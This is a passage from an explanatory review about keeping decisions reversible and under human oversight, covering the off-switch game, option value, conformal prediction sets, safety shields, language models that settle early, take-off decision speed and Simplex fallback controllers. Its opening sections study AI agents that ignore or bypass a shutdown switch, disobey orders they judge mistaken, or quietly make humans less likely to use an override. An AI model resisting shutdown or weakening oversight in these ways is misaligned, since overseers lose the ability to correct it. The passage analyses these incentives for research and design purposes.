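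Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the loss. The faulty robot ignores the switch because both 2 and 54 are better than the 0 it would get for shutting down, even if it is quite uncertain which of the two applies.

Wiring the switch so that the robot must obey it solves this version of the game. The human orders the safe action and then a shutdown. Working robots yield 1 and faulty ones yield 0, for an average of 0.9. The loss returns if a faulty robot can take a route that never reaches the switch. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend as little as possible on the rest of the system being correct, since people need it most when other parts have failed.

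#### Errors by the human

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study human error using a model in which a person gives a series of orders and a robot uses them to infer what the person wants. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot obeys every order only when the person is perfectly rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway. The incentive to defer can therefore fade as the robot becomes more certain.

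In their simulations, with ten actions and ten features that the person might care about, a robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still did better than the blindly obedient one. The purchasing system had the first kind of gap, because its price comparison left out late deliveries. An agent that modelled the reviewer as caring only about price would have treated her preference for B as a mistake.

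Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and calculates how often it would have obeyed if each had been the first it received. With one standard method of inference, it should find that it would nearly always have obeyed. If it doesn't, its model probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying. They advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues consider it desirable for an agent to ignore a mistaken shutdown command, while Carey considers it a flaw. The worked example supports Carey's caution, since the agent that overrules a poor reviewer uses the same calculation as the overconfident agent that bypasses a good one.

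#### Later replies

*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that an agent of this type shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Another is that the agent knows everything the human has observed, which is hard for oversight to meet. The purchasing reviewer, for example, was useful because she knew about A's late deliveries and the system didn't take them into account.

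In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that is certain of both its goal and its competence. For such an agent, human override has no corrective value and can only reduce the chance of reaching the goal. Clark argues that even correctly specifying human welfare as the goal would not remove the incentive to weaken the override, because the agent could make people less likely to use it without harming anyone. The incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain of its objective, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational. The argument is theoretical, and Clark says researchers dispute how common such certainty is among agents.

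The off-switch game therefore gives designers a reason to make an agent uncertain about its objective, but this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the agent will let humans switch it off. Proposals for corrigible agents are meant to secure obedience by other means.

### What openness costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces what it achieves, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

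Delay is usually the most obvious drawback of keeping an alternative open. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) considers a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Starting now is worth 1 on average. A planner who waits to learn the outcome invests only in the good case, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average before any allowance for delay. If each unit of later benefit counts for β units today, waiting is worth 1.5β, which is better than starting now only when β is above two thirds. Of this 1.5β, 0.5β is the quasi-option value, the gain from learning before deciding, and β is what the postponed project would be worth even if the planner learned nothing. A planner who compared only the quasi-option value with the immediate return of 1 would never wait, so Traeger adds the two parts together.

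In the worked example, if delay lowers the value of waiting by c, waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth 8 − c. Starting provisionally is worth 8 − 4q, where q is the probability that undoing fails. Waiting is therefore better only if c is less than 4q. If c is 1, the system should start provisionally when undoing fails less than a quarter of the time, and wait when it fails more often.

Delay can also eliminate options. A purchasing system can lose B's offer while it waits for approval, whereas a planner who waits in the economists' model keeps every choice.

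Keeping an alternative open can also mean paying for storage and giving up the benefits of commitment. Someone has to pay for B's extension, for spare stock, or for running the old version of a program in case the new one fails. A supplier may charge more for an order that the buyer can cancel. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) mentions a student who takes two majors to keep two careers possible and ends up an expert in neither subject.

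### Paying too much to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely also tested whether people pay more for an open option than it is worth. Their participants played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a small random sum, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. All the doors stayed available for some players, but for others each click shrank the two unused doors by a fifteenth of their original width. A door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good, but clicking on it before then restored its full size.

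In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players whose doors could disappear changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the other players. They earned 14 percent less than they could have by staying in one room throughout, while the others earned 8 percent less. This alone doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because the players had to explore to find out what the rooms paid.

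The second experiment, in which 105 people had 50 clicks each, tested that explanation. Some players had a practice round, and others were told in advance that all three rooms paid the same on average. These players changed rooms less than uninformed players did, but disappearing doors still led to more switching, and the information did not significantly change the size of that effect. Players with permanent doors stopped visiting their least-used room after about 10 clicks, while those with disappearing doors kept returning to it until about click 27.

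In the third experiment, 86 people had 100 practice clicks before the paid round. Each move used up a click, and some participants also paid 3 cents per move. Disappearing doors still raised the number of moves, from 5.4 to 13.3. Shin and Ariely say the fee doubled the cost of moving, but the average payoff in their table was 10 cents a click, so the fee added only about 30 percent. The evidence that people ignore the price is therefore weaker than they suggest.

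The fourth experiment tested why people do this, with 91 participants in five groups. The rooms now had different average payouts of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents. In three groups, players could bring back a vanished door for a fee of 0, 6 or 30 cents.

| Condition | Average number of moves |
|---|---|
| Doors always available | 6.1 |
| Doors disappear for good | 12.8 |
| Doors disappear, free to restore | 10.4 |
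| Doors disappear, 6 cents to restore | 13.0 |
| Doors disappear, 30 cents to restore | 12.1 |

When restoring a door is free, the player loses nothing if it disappears, because one click reopens it and enters the room, just as with a permanent door. Players who could restore doors for free still moved significantly more often than those with permanent doors, and the size of the fee made no significant difference. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were avoiding the experience of losing an option more than they were protecting their future freedom to choose. Each group had only about 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the fee.

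An overseer who watches an offer's expiry time approach faces a choice similar to the players', though none of them was supervising an automated system. She might agree to B's 400-euro fee for an extension worth 250 euros. If she worked out the extension's value before the countdown started, she would have a limit to hold to.

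## Keeping several options in view while the system chooses

Software can remove options from consideration before anyone has placed an order or signed anything. A program that compares suppliers may drop most of them in a first filter, or settle on one early and look only for information about that one. The reviewer never sees the other offers, even though they may all still be open. Planning, engineering and machine learning each have techniques that delay or limit this narrowing, and several experiments have measured how well people choose from the resulting sets of options.

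### Putting off choices that can wait

Least-commitment planning dates from the 1970s, when AI researchers such as Earl Sacerdoti wanted programs that could plan without fixing the order of every step at the start. A planner that writes a fixed sequence has to back up whenever an early step turns out to be in the wrong place. A least-commitment planner instead stores a set of steps and adds an order only where it needs one:

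1. Pick a condition that some step needs and that nothing yet provides.
2. Find or add a step that provides it, and require only that this step come first.
3. If a third step could destroy the condition in between, move that step earlier or later.
4. Repeat until every condition has a source.

Suppose the purchasing system has five steps: check credit, fetch delivery records, let the reviewer choose, place the order, and notify the losing bidders. The review must follow the first two steps, and the order must follow the review. The first two steps can run in either order and the notices could go out at any point, so there are ten possible sequences. But the offers must still be open during the review, and a bidder who receives a notice may sell its stock. The third rule therefore puts the notices after the review, which leaves four sequences. The planner has no reason to choose among these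 four yet.

It can treat the supplier the same way, planning to "order from X" and leaving X blank until some condition rules suppliers out. But the method protects only conditions that someone has written down. If nobody has recorded that a notice can end an offer, all ten sequences look equally good. Keeping track of the open choices also takes computing time, and by the late 1990s planners that built fixed sequences were solving most standard test problems faster.

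Engineers can keep whole designs open. Ward, Liker and colleagues reported in *The Second Toyota Paradox* (1995) that Toyota explored more designs than its competitors and settled on one later, yet developed cars quickly. The more common method is to pick one design early and revise it until it works, so a change by one team can force another to start again. At Toyota, each team worked out a range of designs it could accept, and the teams looked for the overlap. For example, if one team can accept an engine bay 60 to 70 cm wide and another needs 66 to 80 cm, they can continue with 66 to 70 cm. If each had started with its preferred width, say 62 and 75 cm, at least one would have had to redo its work.

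With this *set-based design*, an overseer who rejects the leading design can turn to alternatives that engineers have already developed, but it also means paying for prototypes that nobody will use. The Toyota studies relied on interviews and company cases, so they can't separate the effect of late decisions from Toyota's other advantages, such as its close relations with suppliers.

### Answer sets with a chosen error rate

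Most machine-learning classifiers report the answer with the highest estimated probability. *Conformal prediction* uses the same probabilities to produce a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. The simplest version needs some past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model:

1. For each past case, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
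2. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case x, return every answer y whose score is no higher than q.

> C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q }

Suppose a model identifies broken machine parts from photographs, and its scores on nine past cases were 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With an error rate of 20 percent, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.70. The set then contains every part that the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

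| Bearing | Seal | Valve | Answer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Bearing |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Bearing, seal |
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Bearing, seal, valve |

The set grows when the model is unsure. If new cases resemble the past ones, it contains the right part at least 80 percent of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model needs larger sets. The 80 percent is an average over all cases, so the sets might include the right part 95 percent of the time for common parts, which make up two thirds of the cases, and only 50 percent of the time for rare ones.

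The guarantee also assumes that there is a right answer. There is one when the system identifies the part in a photograph, but there may be none when the company chooses between a cheap supplier and a punctual one. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises this problem for a philosophical standard that requires automated systems to respond to the relevant human reasons. Even after people weigh those reasons, the reasons may not favour a single course of action. Then a conformal set can't be guaranteed to include the right option, and a safer rule is to keep every admissible option that no other option beats on all counts.

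### Removing only unsafe actions

A *shield* is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions and lets the agent choose among the others. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the method for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The designer writes a safety rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond. A computer then finds all the states from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the surroundings do, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of them. Shields are closely related to the maximally permissive supervisor.

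Suppose the rule is that the company must always be able to buy the parts from some supplier within its 13,000-euro budget. When C is the only supplier left, at 12,900 euros, the shield blocks a non-refundable courier booking for 200 euros because the total would exceed the budget. It allows one for 50 euros, even if the booking is a waste of money.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the agent's choice afterward and replace it if it is unsafe. The first arrangement suits an overseer better because she can read the same list and see what else was possible. Either arrangement protects B only if the rule mentions B.

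### When a shorter menu helps

Other systems remove options because they look unpromising. Their designers want to improve the person's choice, and they have some evidence that it works.

The idea came from a problem with single recommendations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people often struggled to tell from a model's stated confidence when to trust it. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving experts a conformal set and requiring them to choose from it. A smaller set makes the choice easier but is more likely to leave out the right answer. Suppose an expert working alone is right 60 percent of the time, and picks the right answer 80 percent of the time when the set contains it. If the set contains it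 in 95 percent of cases, she is right in 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 percent of cases. If the set contains it in only 70 percent of cases, she is right in 56 percent and would do better without help.

That paper tested the method in simulations. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez followed it in 2024 with an experiment in which 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who saw it but could pick any category.

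*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people classified images, emotions in short texts, and names in sentences. Some received conformal sets, and others received sets of a fixed size that contained the right answer equally often. People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate, probably because those sets were shorter in easy cases and longer in hard ones. A later experiment by the same researchers found that conformal sets can help with some groups of cases more than others, and that forcing the same error rate on every group made this disparity worse.

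#### Choosing among burning tiles

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a series of linked decisions. In the study, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire might then spread from the others. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and the player could choose only from those with high enough scores.

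The rule first rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0. It then adds a small random boost, which makes the menu's size change smoothly with ε, and keeps every action whose score is within ε of the best. The player can choose any burning tile when ε is 1, but only the agent's highest-scoring tile when ε is 0 and there is almost no random boost. Because the range includes both extremes, the best setting can't be worse on average than either the player or the agent alone.

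The best setting was about 0.1. Players who used it had results 29.65 percent better than unaided players and 2.31 percent better than the AI agent, measured mainly by how many tiles caught fire. So most of the improvement came from the agent's advice, and the players' own choices added a little. The real gain from those choices may be smaller, because the researchers picked the best of several dozen settings using the same games in which they measured its advantage.

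The same rule would have removed supplier B. If the purchasing system scores the three offers by price, A gets 1, B gets 0.86 and C gets 0. B is 0.14 below the best score, so with ε at 0.1 the menu contains only A. The average result might still be good, because A is usually a sensible choice, but the reviewer could not use what she knows about A's late deliveries. Straitouri and colleagues argue that people add most when they have information the system lacks. In those cases, a menu based on the system's scores is also most likely to leave out the option they want.

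*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, a 2024 paper from the same research group, measures this loss by counting the cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong because she had to choose from the set. In the example above, the set omits the right answer in 5 percent of cases. If the expert would have found it alone in 60 percent of these, restricting her to the set causes an error in 3 percent of all cases. The paper gives a way to keep this rate below a chosen limit, and finds that a lower limit can reduce average accuracy.

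A company could use the short menu for routine choices and still keep the other admissible offers, with their expiry times, where the reviewer can access them. The photograph experiment suggests that people who can choose outside the menu will sometimes be wrong to do so. This is less of a problem if the company asks them to give a reason, such as the late deliveries, before they see the full list.

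### Counting the alternatives

Economists have a formal version of the view that more options are better. In 1979, David Kreps published a theory of people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, without knowing what they will want by then. Under his assumptions, such a person ranks menus as if she imagined several possible future tastes, found the best item for each, and added up the values:

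> V(menu) = Σ over tastes s of [ max over items x in the menu of u(x, s) ]

Suppose the reviewer may turn out to care only about price or only about punctuality. She gives A 10 points for price and 2 for punctuality, B 9 and 9, and C 2 and 8. A menu's value is its best price score plus its best punctuality score, so A alone is worth 10 + 2 = 12, and adding B raises the value to 10 + 9 = 19. Adding C then changes nothing, because B is better than C on both counts. But if B's offer expires, C raises the value from 12 to 10 + 8 = 18. An option that adds nothing while a better one is available can therefore be worth keeping as a fallback.

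In this formula, adding an item never lowers a menu's value, since the maximum of a larger set can't be smaller. The players in the fire game did better with fewer tiles because people don't always find the best item. Kreps assumes the person chooses correctly once she knows her tastes, so his result supports keeping options available more than it supports showing all of them at once.

Pattanaik and Xu tried to measure freedom of choice without referring to tastes at all. Their 1990 paper starts from three rules:

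- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than one with either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies all three rules, and that it ranks sets of options by the number of items in them. By this measure, ten resellers offering the same factory's parts give the reviewer more freedom than three different suppliers do. Pattanaik and Xu themselves considered the result unsatisfactory. If one traveller can go only by train and another only by blue car, the first rule ranks them equally. If both can now also use a red car, the third rule still ranks them equally, although one has a train and a car while the other has two cars.

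One remedy is to measure how different the options are. Martin Weitzman proposed such a measure in 1992, mainly for conserving species. Each new item adds its distance from the nearest item already counted, and the items are counted in whichever order gives the largest total. If the first item counts as 1, near-copies are 0.05 apart and dissimilar suppliers are 1 apart, then ten near-copies have a diversity of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, while three dissimilar suppliers have a diversity of 3. The result depends on the distances someone chooses. Distances based on price alone would put A and B close together.

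To support recovery, the distance between options should also reflect what could make them disappear. If each of three independent suppliers has a 20 percent chance of running out of stock, the chance of losing all three is 0.8 percent. Ten resellers that depend on one factory with the same 20 percent risk can all run out together, so the chance of losing all ten is still 20 percent.

### Language models that settle early

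A language model can narrow a decision by answering before the user has finished explaining. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one maths problem, the user asks when a boy will have enough snowballs and mentions only later that some of them melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39 percent lower than when the models received the full task in one message. When they received the same pieces as a single list, they performed 95 percent as well as they did with the original task, so rewording the task explains little of the drop.

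When the task was split across several messages, the models' best runs became only 16 percent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues trace part of the problem to early answers. The models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed complete solutions and kept relying on them after new facts arrived. Repeating all the user's messages at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, still below the 93.0 percent it scored with the full task in one message.

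Newer models still have the problem, though less so in programming. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop had shrunk to 33 percent, with some models losing only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had the simulated user also change details and switch tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent in maths but only from 86 to 80 percent in repairing software. Losses are smaller when models can look up documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) found an average loss of 11.7 percent across ten such models when the search used the whole conversation.

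#### Options the user has rejected

An overseer often asks about an alternative before deciding against it. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking affects the result. In their example, a user who wants four bags asks about buying two, then either stays with four or switches to two. They ran 414 tasks on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

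| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7% |
| Task spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| The same, with two extra questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| The same, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| The same, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

A rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 8 points, but the neutral questions lowered it by 4.4, so about half the loss came from the longer conversation. The rest seems to come from the proposal. In a wider group of ten models, about 60 percent of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected detail, so a reviewer who asks about B and stays with A might get an order to A with B's delivery date. After accepted changes, 31 percent of the new errors contained the old detail, so switching to another option doesn't always remove the first one's details.

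The large drop from one message to several needs more cautious interpretation. On database tasks, seven of the eight models scored between 36 and 43 percent when the task came in pieces, despite large differences in ability. This similarity suggests that the way the researchers divided these tasks caused some of the failures. In programming, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93 percent with the task in pieces and 85 percent after a rejected proposal.

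Researchers disagree about why language models do worse when a task is revealed over several messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not a lack of ability. Training results fit this view. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer a gradually revealed task as they would if given it all at once, and the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

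#### Settling while reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning can also settle on an action before they finish reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured when an agent's preferred action stopped changing. The agents did consider other actions, changing their preference six times on average, but the median point at which they settled was about halfway through the reasoning.

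In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut off two models' reasoning at eleven points and asked for an answer each time. On a test of common sense, the reasoning contained 2.8 times as many logical flaws when the final answer was already fixed near the start as when it was not. On three harder tests, the difference was only 10 to 30 percent. An overseer who reads such reasoning to find out why the model rejected an option may be reading a justification written after the choice.

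Settling early is sometimes reasonable, because some questions are easy. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a model on the same questions ten times and compared its internal states partway through. The model behaved more consistently when these states were similar, but the states were about as similar for questions it consistently got wrong as for those it got right. Ten runs that all recommend A are therefore not ten independent assessments, and their agreement doesn't show that A is the best choice.

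Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, make a research agent wait before it accepts a conclusion. A second model estimates how far the conclusion would narrow the competing explanations (κ), how much contrary evidence it would push aside (λ), and how much later work would need redoing if it were wrong (γ). It also estimates the chance that further research would expose an error (TC). The agent may accept the conclusion only if

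> (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC) < 0.35

Estimates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.5. If further research has a 50 percent chance of exposing an error, the result is 0.25 and the agent may go ahead. If the chance is 20 percent, the result is 0.40, so the agent has to keep the other explanations open and look for more evidence. With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7 to 13.1 percent, and the agent took 14 percent longer. Reports by the newer GPT-5.4 also improved, covering 40.3 percent of the expected findings on one test, up from 36.5 percent. Abaskohi and colleagues didn't check the four estimates, so the gate may work for reasons other than those in the formula.

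### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller's 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* proposes a different division of work. Most decision aids recommend one option and explain why, which draws the person's attention to that option and encourages her to accept or reject it as a whole. In Miller's *evaluative AI*, the person names the hypotheses she wants to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against each without recommending any. The purchasing reviewer could ask about B and learn that it costs 400 euros more but has delivered on time. Asking about A would bring up its two late deliveries, if the system has access to the delivery records.

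Miller's paper is conceptual, but Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the idea in 2024. People made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against each hypothesis than when given a recommendation. They relied less on the system when it was wrong, but also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. The approach takes people more time, and they may never ask about an option they haven't thought of, so the system still has to list the admissible options.

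A language model that has already chosen A may also give one-sided evidence about B. The company could reduce this risk by asking about each supplier in a separate conversation, so that the conversation about B doesn't include the model's earlier answer about A.

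## Holding a decision before it takes effect

A designer can make a system wait after it picks an option, while a person, a timer or a second program determines whether the action goes ahead. Similarly, pilots have a limited, carefully calculated time during every take-off in which they can still choose to stop.

### Decision speed on the runway

A crew that notices a fault during the take-off run can brake or continue the take-off. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994) defines V1, the speed that separates these options. It is the highest speed at which the crew can start to brake and still stop on the runway, and the lowest at which they can lose the most critical engine and still take off safely. These two speeds coincide only if the aircraft's weight suits the runway.

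Suppose an aircraft accelerates at 2 m/s² on two engines and 1 m/s² on one, and brakes at 4 m/s². It lifts off at 80 m/s and then needs 300 m to climb to the required 35 feet. The FAA's *§ 25.109 Accelerate-stop distance* adds the distance covered in two seconds at V1 to the stopping calculation. If an engine fails at speed V, and the crew reacts at once, the distances from the start of the run are

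> stop: V²/4 + 2V + V²/8
>
> continue on one engine: V²/4 + (80² − V²)/2 + 300

| Runway | Highest speed for stopping | Lowest speed for continuing on one engine |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 m | 77 m/s | 66 m/s |
| 2,160 m | 73 m/s | 73 m/s |
| 2,000 m | 70 m/s | 77 m/s |

On the longest runway, any V1 from 66 to 77 m/s works. On the shortest, an engine failure between 70 and 77 m/s would leave the crew unable to stop or take off.

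Airlines have to rule out that gap before departure. The eCFR's *§ 121.189 Airplanes*, a US federal rule, limits take-off weight so that the stopping distance fits within the runway plus any stopway, an area beyond the runway's end that can support a braking aircraft. The take-off distance must fit within the runway plus any clearway, an obstacle-free area that the aircraft can climb over. A lighter aircraft accelerates faster and lifts off at a lower speed, so an airline can close the gap by carrying less freight. The calculation must also account for temperature, wind, altitude and runway slope.

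Until V1, a crew with both engines running can choose to stop or take off. If an engine fails early in the run, stopping may be the only option. After V1, the crew can count only on being able to take off.

V1 is the speed by which a crew must take the first braking action if it is going to stop, so it has to decide before reaching V1. Lacagnina (2011), in *High Time to Redefine V1*, complains that several accident investigators still call it "takeoff decision speed", a definition the FAA dropped because it suggested that the crew could wait until V1 to decide. On the 2,160 m runway, a crew that brakes two seconds late is already travelling at 77 m/s and needs about 230 m more than it has. The *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, produced by the FAA and the industry, covers 74 overruns up to 1990. In 58 percent of them, the crew began stopping after V1. The guide estimates that about 55 percent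 of the aircraft could have continued the take-off.

The calculation of V1 assumes an engine failure, but only about a quarter of those crews were responding to engine trouble. The calculation may also leave out poor runway grip, and about a third of the overruns happened on wet, snowy or icy surfaces.

The rule also assumes that the aircraft can fly. *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an MD-83 that could not lift off at Ypsilanti, Michigan, in 2017. Wind had jammed a tail control while the aircraft was parked, and the crew had no way to detect the jam. The captain braked after V1, and the aircraft left the runway at about 115 mph. None of the 116 people aboard was seriously injured, partly because the airport had added a 1,000-foot safety area beyond the runway. The *Pilot Guide*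 allows crews to stop after V1 if they have reason to think the aircraft can't fly, but they then depend on the space beyond the runway.

### Approval gates, timed vetoes and scheduled delays

In office software, the designer chooses how long to hold an action and what happens when the time runs out.

| Design | What goes in | What happens | If nobody answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
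| Approval gate | A proposed action | The system waits for a yes | The action doesn't run | An offer expires during the wait |
| Timed veto | A proposed action and a deadline | A named person can refuse until the deadline | The action runs | The person is away or misses the message |
| Scheduled delay | An action and a start time | Anyone with the right to cancel it can do so before the start | The action runs | Nobody checks the queue in time |

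A scheduled delay gives people time to notice a mistake without requiring anyone to make a decision. For example, a company might hold the first payment to any new bank account in case the account details are fraudulent. The delay has to last until someone is likely to look. If the finance team checks pending payments at 9:00 each morning, a 12-hour hold that starts at 10:00 ends before the next check.

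#### If nobody answers

Under the US Constitution, a president's inaction can either let a bill become law or block it. A bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor returns it within ten days, not counting Sundays. If Congress's adjournment prevents the president from returning the bill in that time, the unsigned bill doesn't become law.

We can compare them using the earlier example of an action that gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2. Suppose a perfect reviewer answers with probability a. On average, the action is worth 8 if she answers and 4 if it runs without her.

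> silence means go: 8a + 4(1 − a)
>
> silence means stop: 8a

Going ahead is better here because the action is worth taking even without review. If the chance of a loss were 0.4, running it unreviewed would be worth −2, so stopping would be better.

This assumes that a stopped action is lost for good. If the reviewer can approve it the next day, and the delay reduces the gain from 10 to 9, stopping an unanswered request is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, more than the 4 from going ahead. The best default therefore depends on whether the action can wait as well as on its average value.

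Unanswered requests may also be worse than average, because someone attempting a fraudulent payment can submit it on a Friday evening, when nobody is likely to answer.

Neither default keeps supplier B's offer open. If nobody answers, the purchasing system could instead place the cancellable order with supplier A and pay B to extend its offer.

### A fallback that is ready before it is needed

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed "two recover" three times. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce systems in which a monitor watches the main controller,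 here the pilot, and a backup takes over when necessary.

The *Simplex architecture* is a common design of this kind. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has three parts:

- An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- A simpler safety controller can keep the system within its limits from a known set of states.
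- A decision module receives the system's state and the advanced controller's proposed command. It either passes the command on or hands control to the safety controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the known set the recoverable states. The module can't wait until the system reaches the edge of this set, because the system keeps moving between checks. A common solution is to shrink the set by the furthest distance the system could move before the next check.

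The earlier car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². Suppose the advanced controller can accelerate by up to 2 m/s². If the module checks every half second, the car could travel 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s before the next check. It would then need 44.1 m to stop, so the module has to brake if the obstacle is less than 54.35 m away. If the module checks every tenth of a second, it can wait to brake until the obstacle is about 43 m away.

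Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the advanced controller. This makes the design attractive for controllers that rely on machine learning, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to two systems with deep-learning components.

The method depends on knowing the recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the limit on designing safe switching rules. The safety controller takes over unnecessarily if engineers estimate the set too small, and may take over too late if they estimate it too large.

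The guarantee also depends on the safety controller and the decision module running correctly in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes one of them. Putting the fallback on separate hardware reduces this risk.

Like a shield, Simplex protects only what its designers specified.

### Moving only if a safe manoeuvre remains

What is safe for a self-driving car changes as other traffic moves, so its planner may have to prepare a new fallback many times during a journey. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) credits Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff with methods for doing this while the car is driving. Their 2018 method calculates regions in which the car can remain safe, leaving out doubtful parts. Their 2021 method checks planned motion by solving convex optimisation problems,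 which computers can do reliably and often quickly.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the basic cycle:

1. The car starts with a fail-safe manoeuvre that the planner has already verified, such as braking to a stop.
2. The planner proposes the next short movement.
3. It looks for a new fail-safe manoeuvre that would begin where that movement ends.
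4. If it finds one, the car makes the movement and stores the new manoeuvre. If not, the car carries out the stored one.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its sensors detect 60 m of clear road ahead. Continuing at that speed for one second would leave 40 m, exactly enough to stop, so the planner allows it. If the sensors have detected no more clear road after that second, continuing for another second would leave only 20 m, so the planner rejects the movement and the car brakes. If they have detected another 20 m, the car can keep going.

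#### Why a safe manoeuvre always remains

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) explains by induction why the car is guaranteed to have a safe manoeuvre at every step. It has one at the start. Suppose it still has one at some later step. The planner approves a new movement only if it has already found a safe manoeuvre for afterwards. If it approves none, the car begins the stored manoeuvre, and the rest of that manoeuvre is still safe at the next step.

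The paper explicitly assumes that the car starts in a safe state with a manoeuvre that keeps it safe, and that the planner's predictions include every position other road users could reach. The manoeuvre must also end somewhere the car can stay, which rules out stopping on a railway crossing. The car must also be able to follow the manoeuvre accurately, which it might not do if the plan ignores ice.

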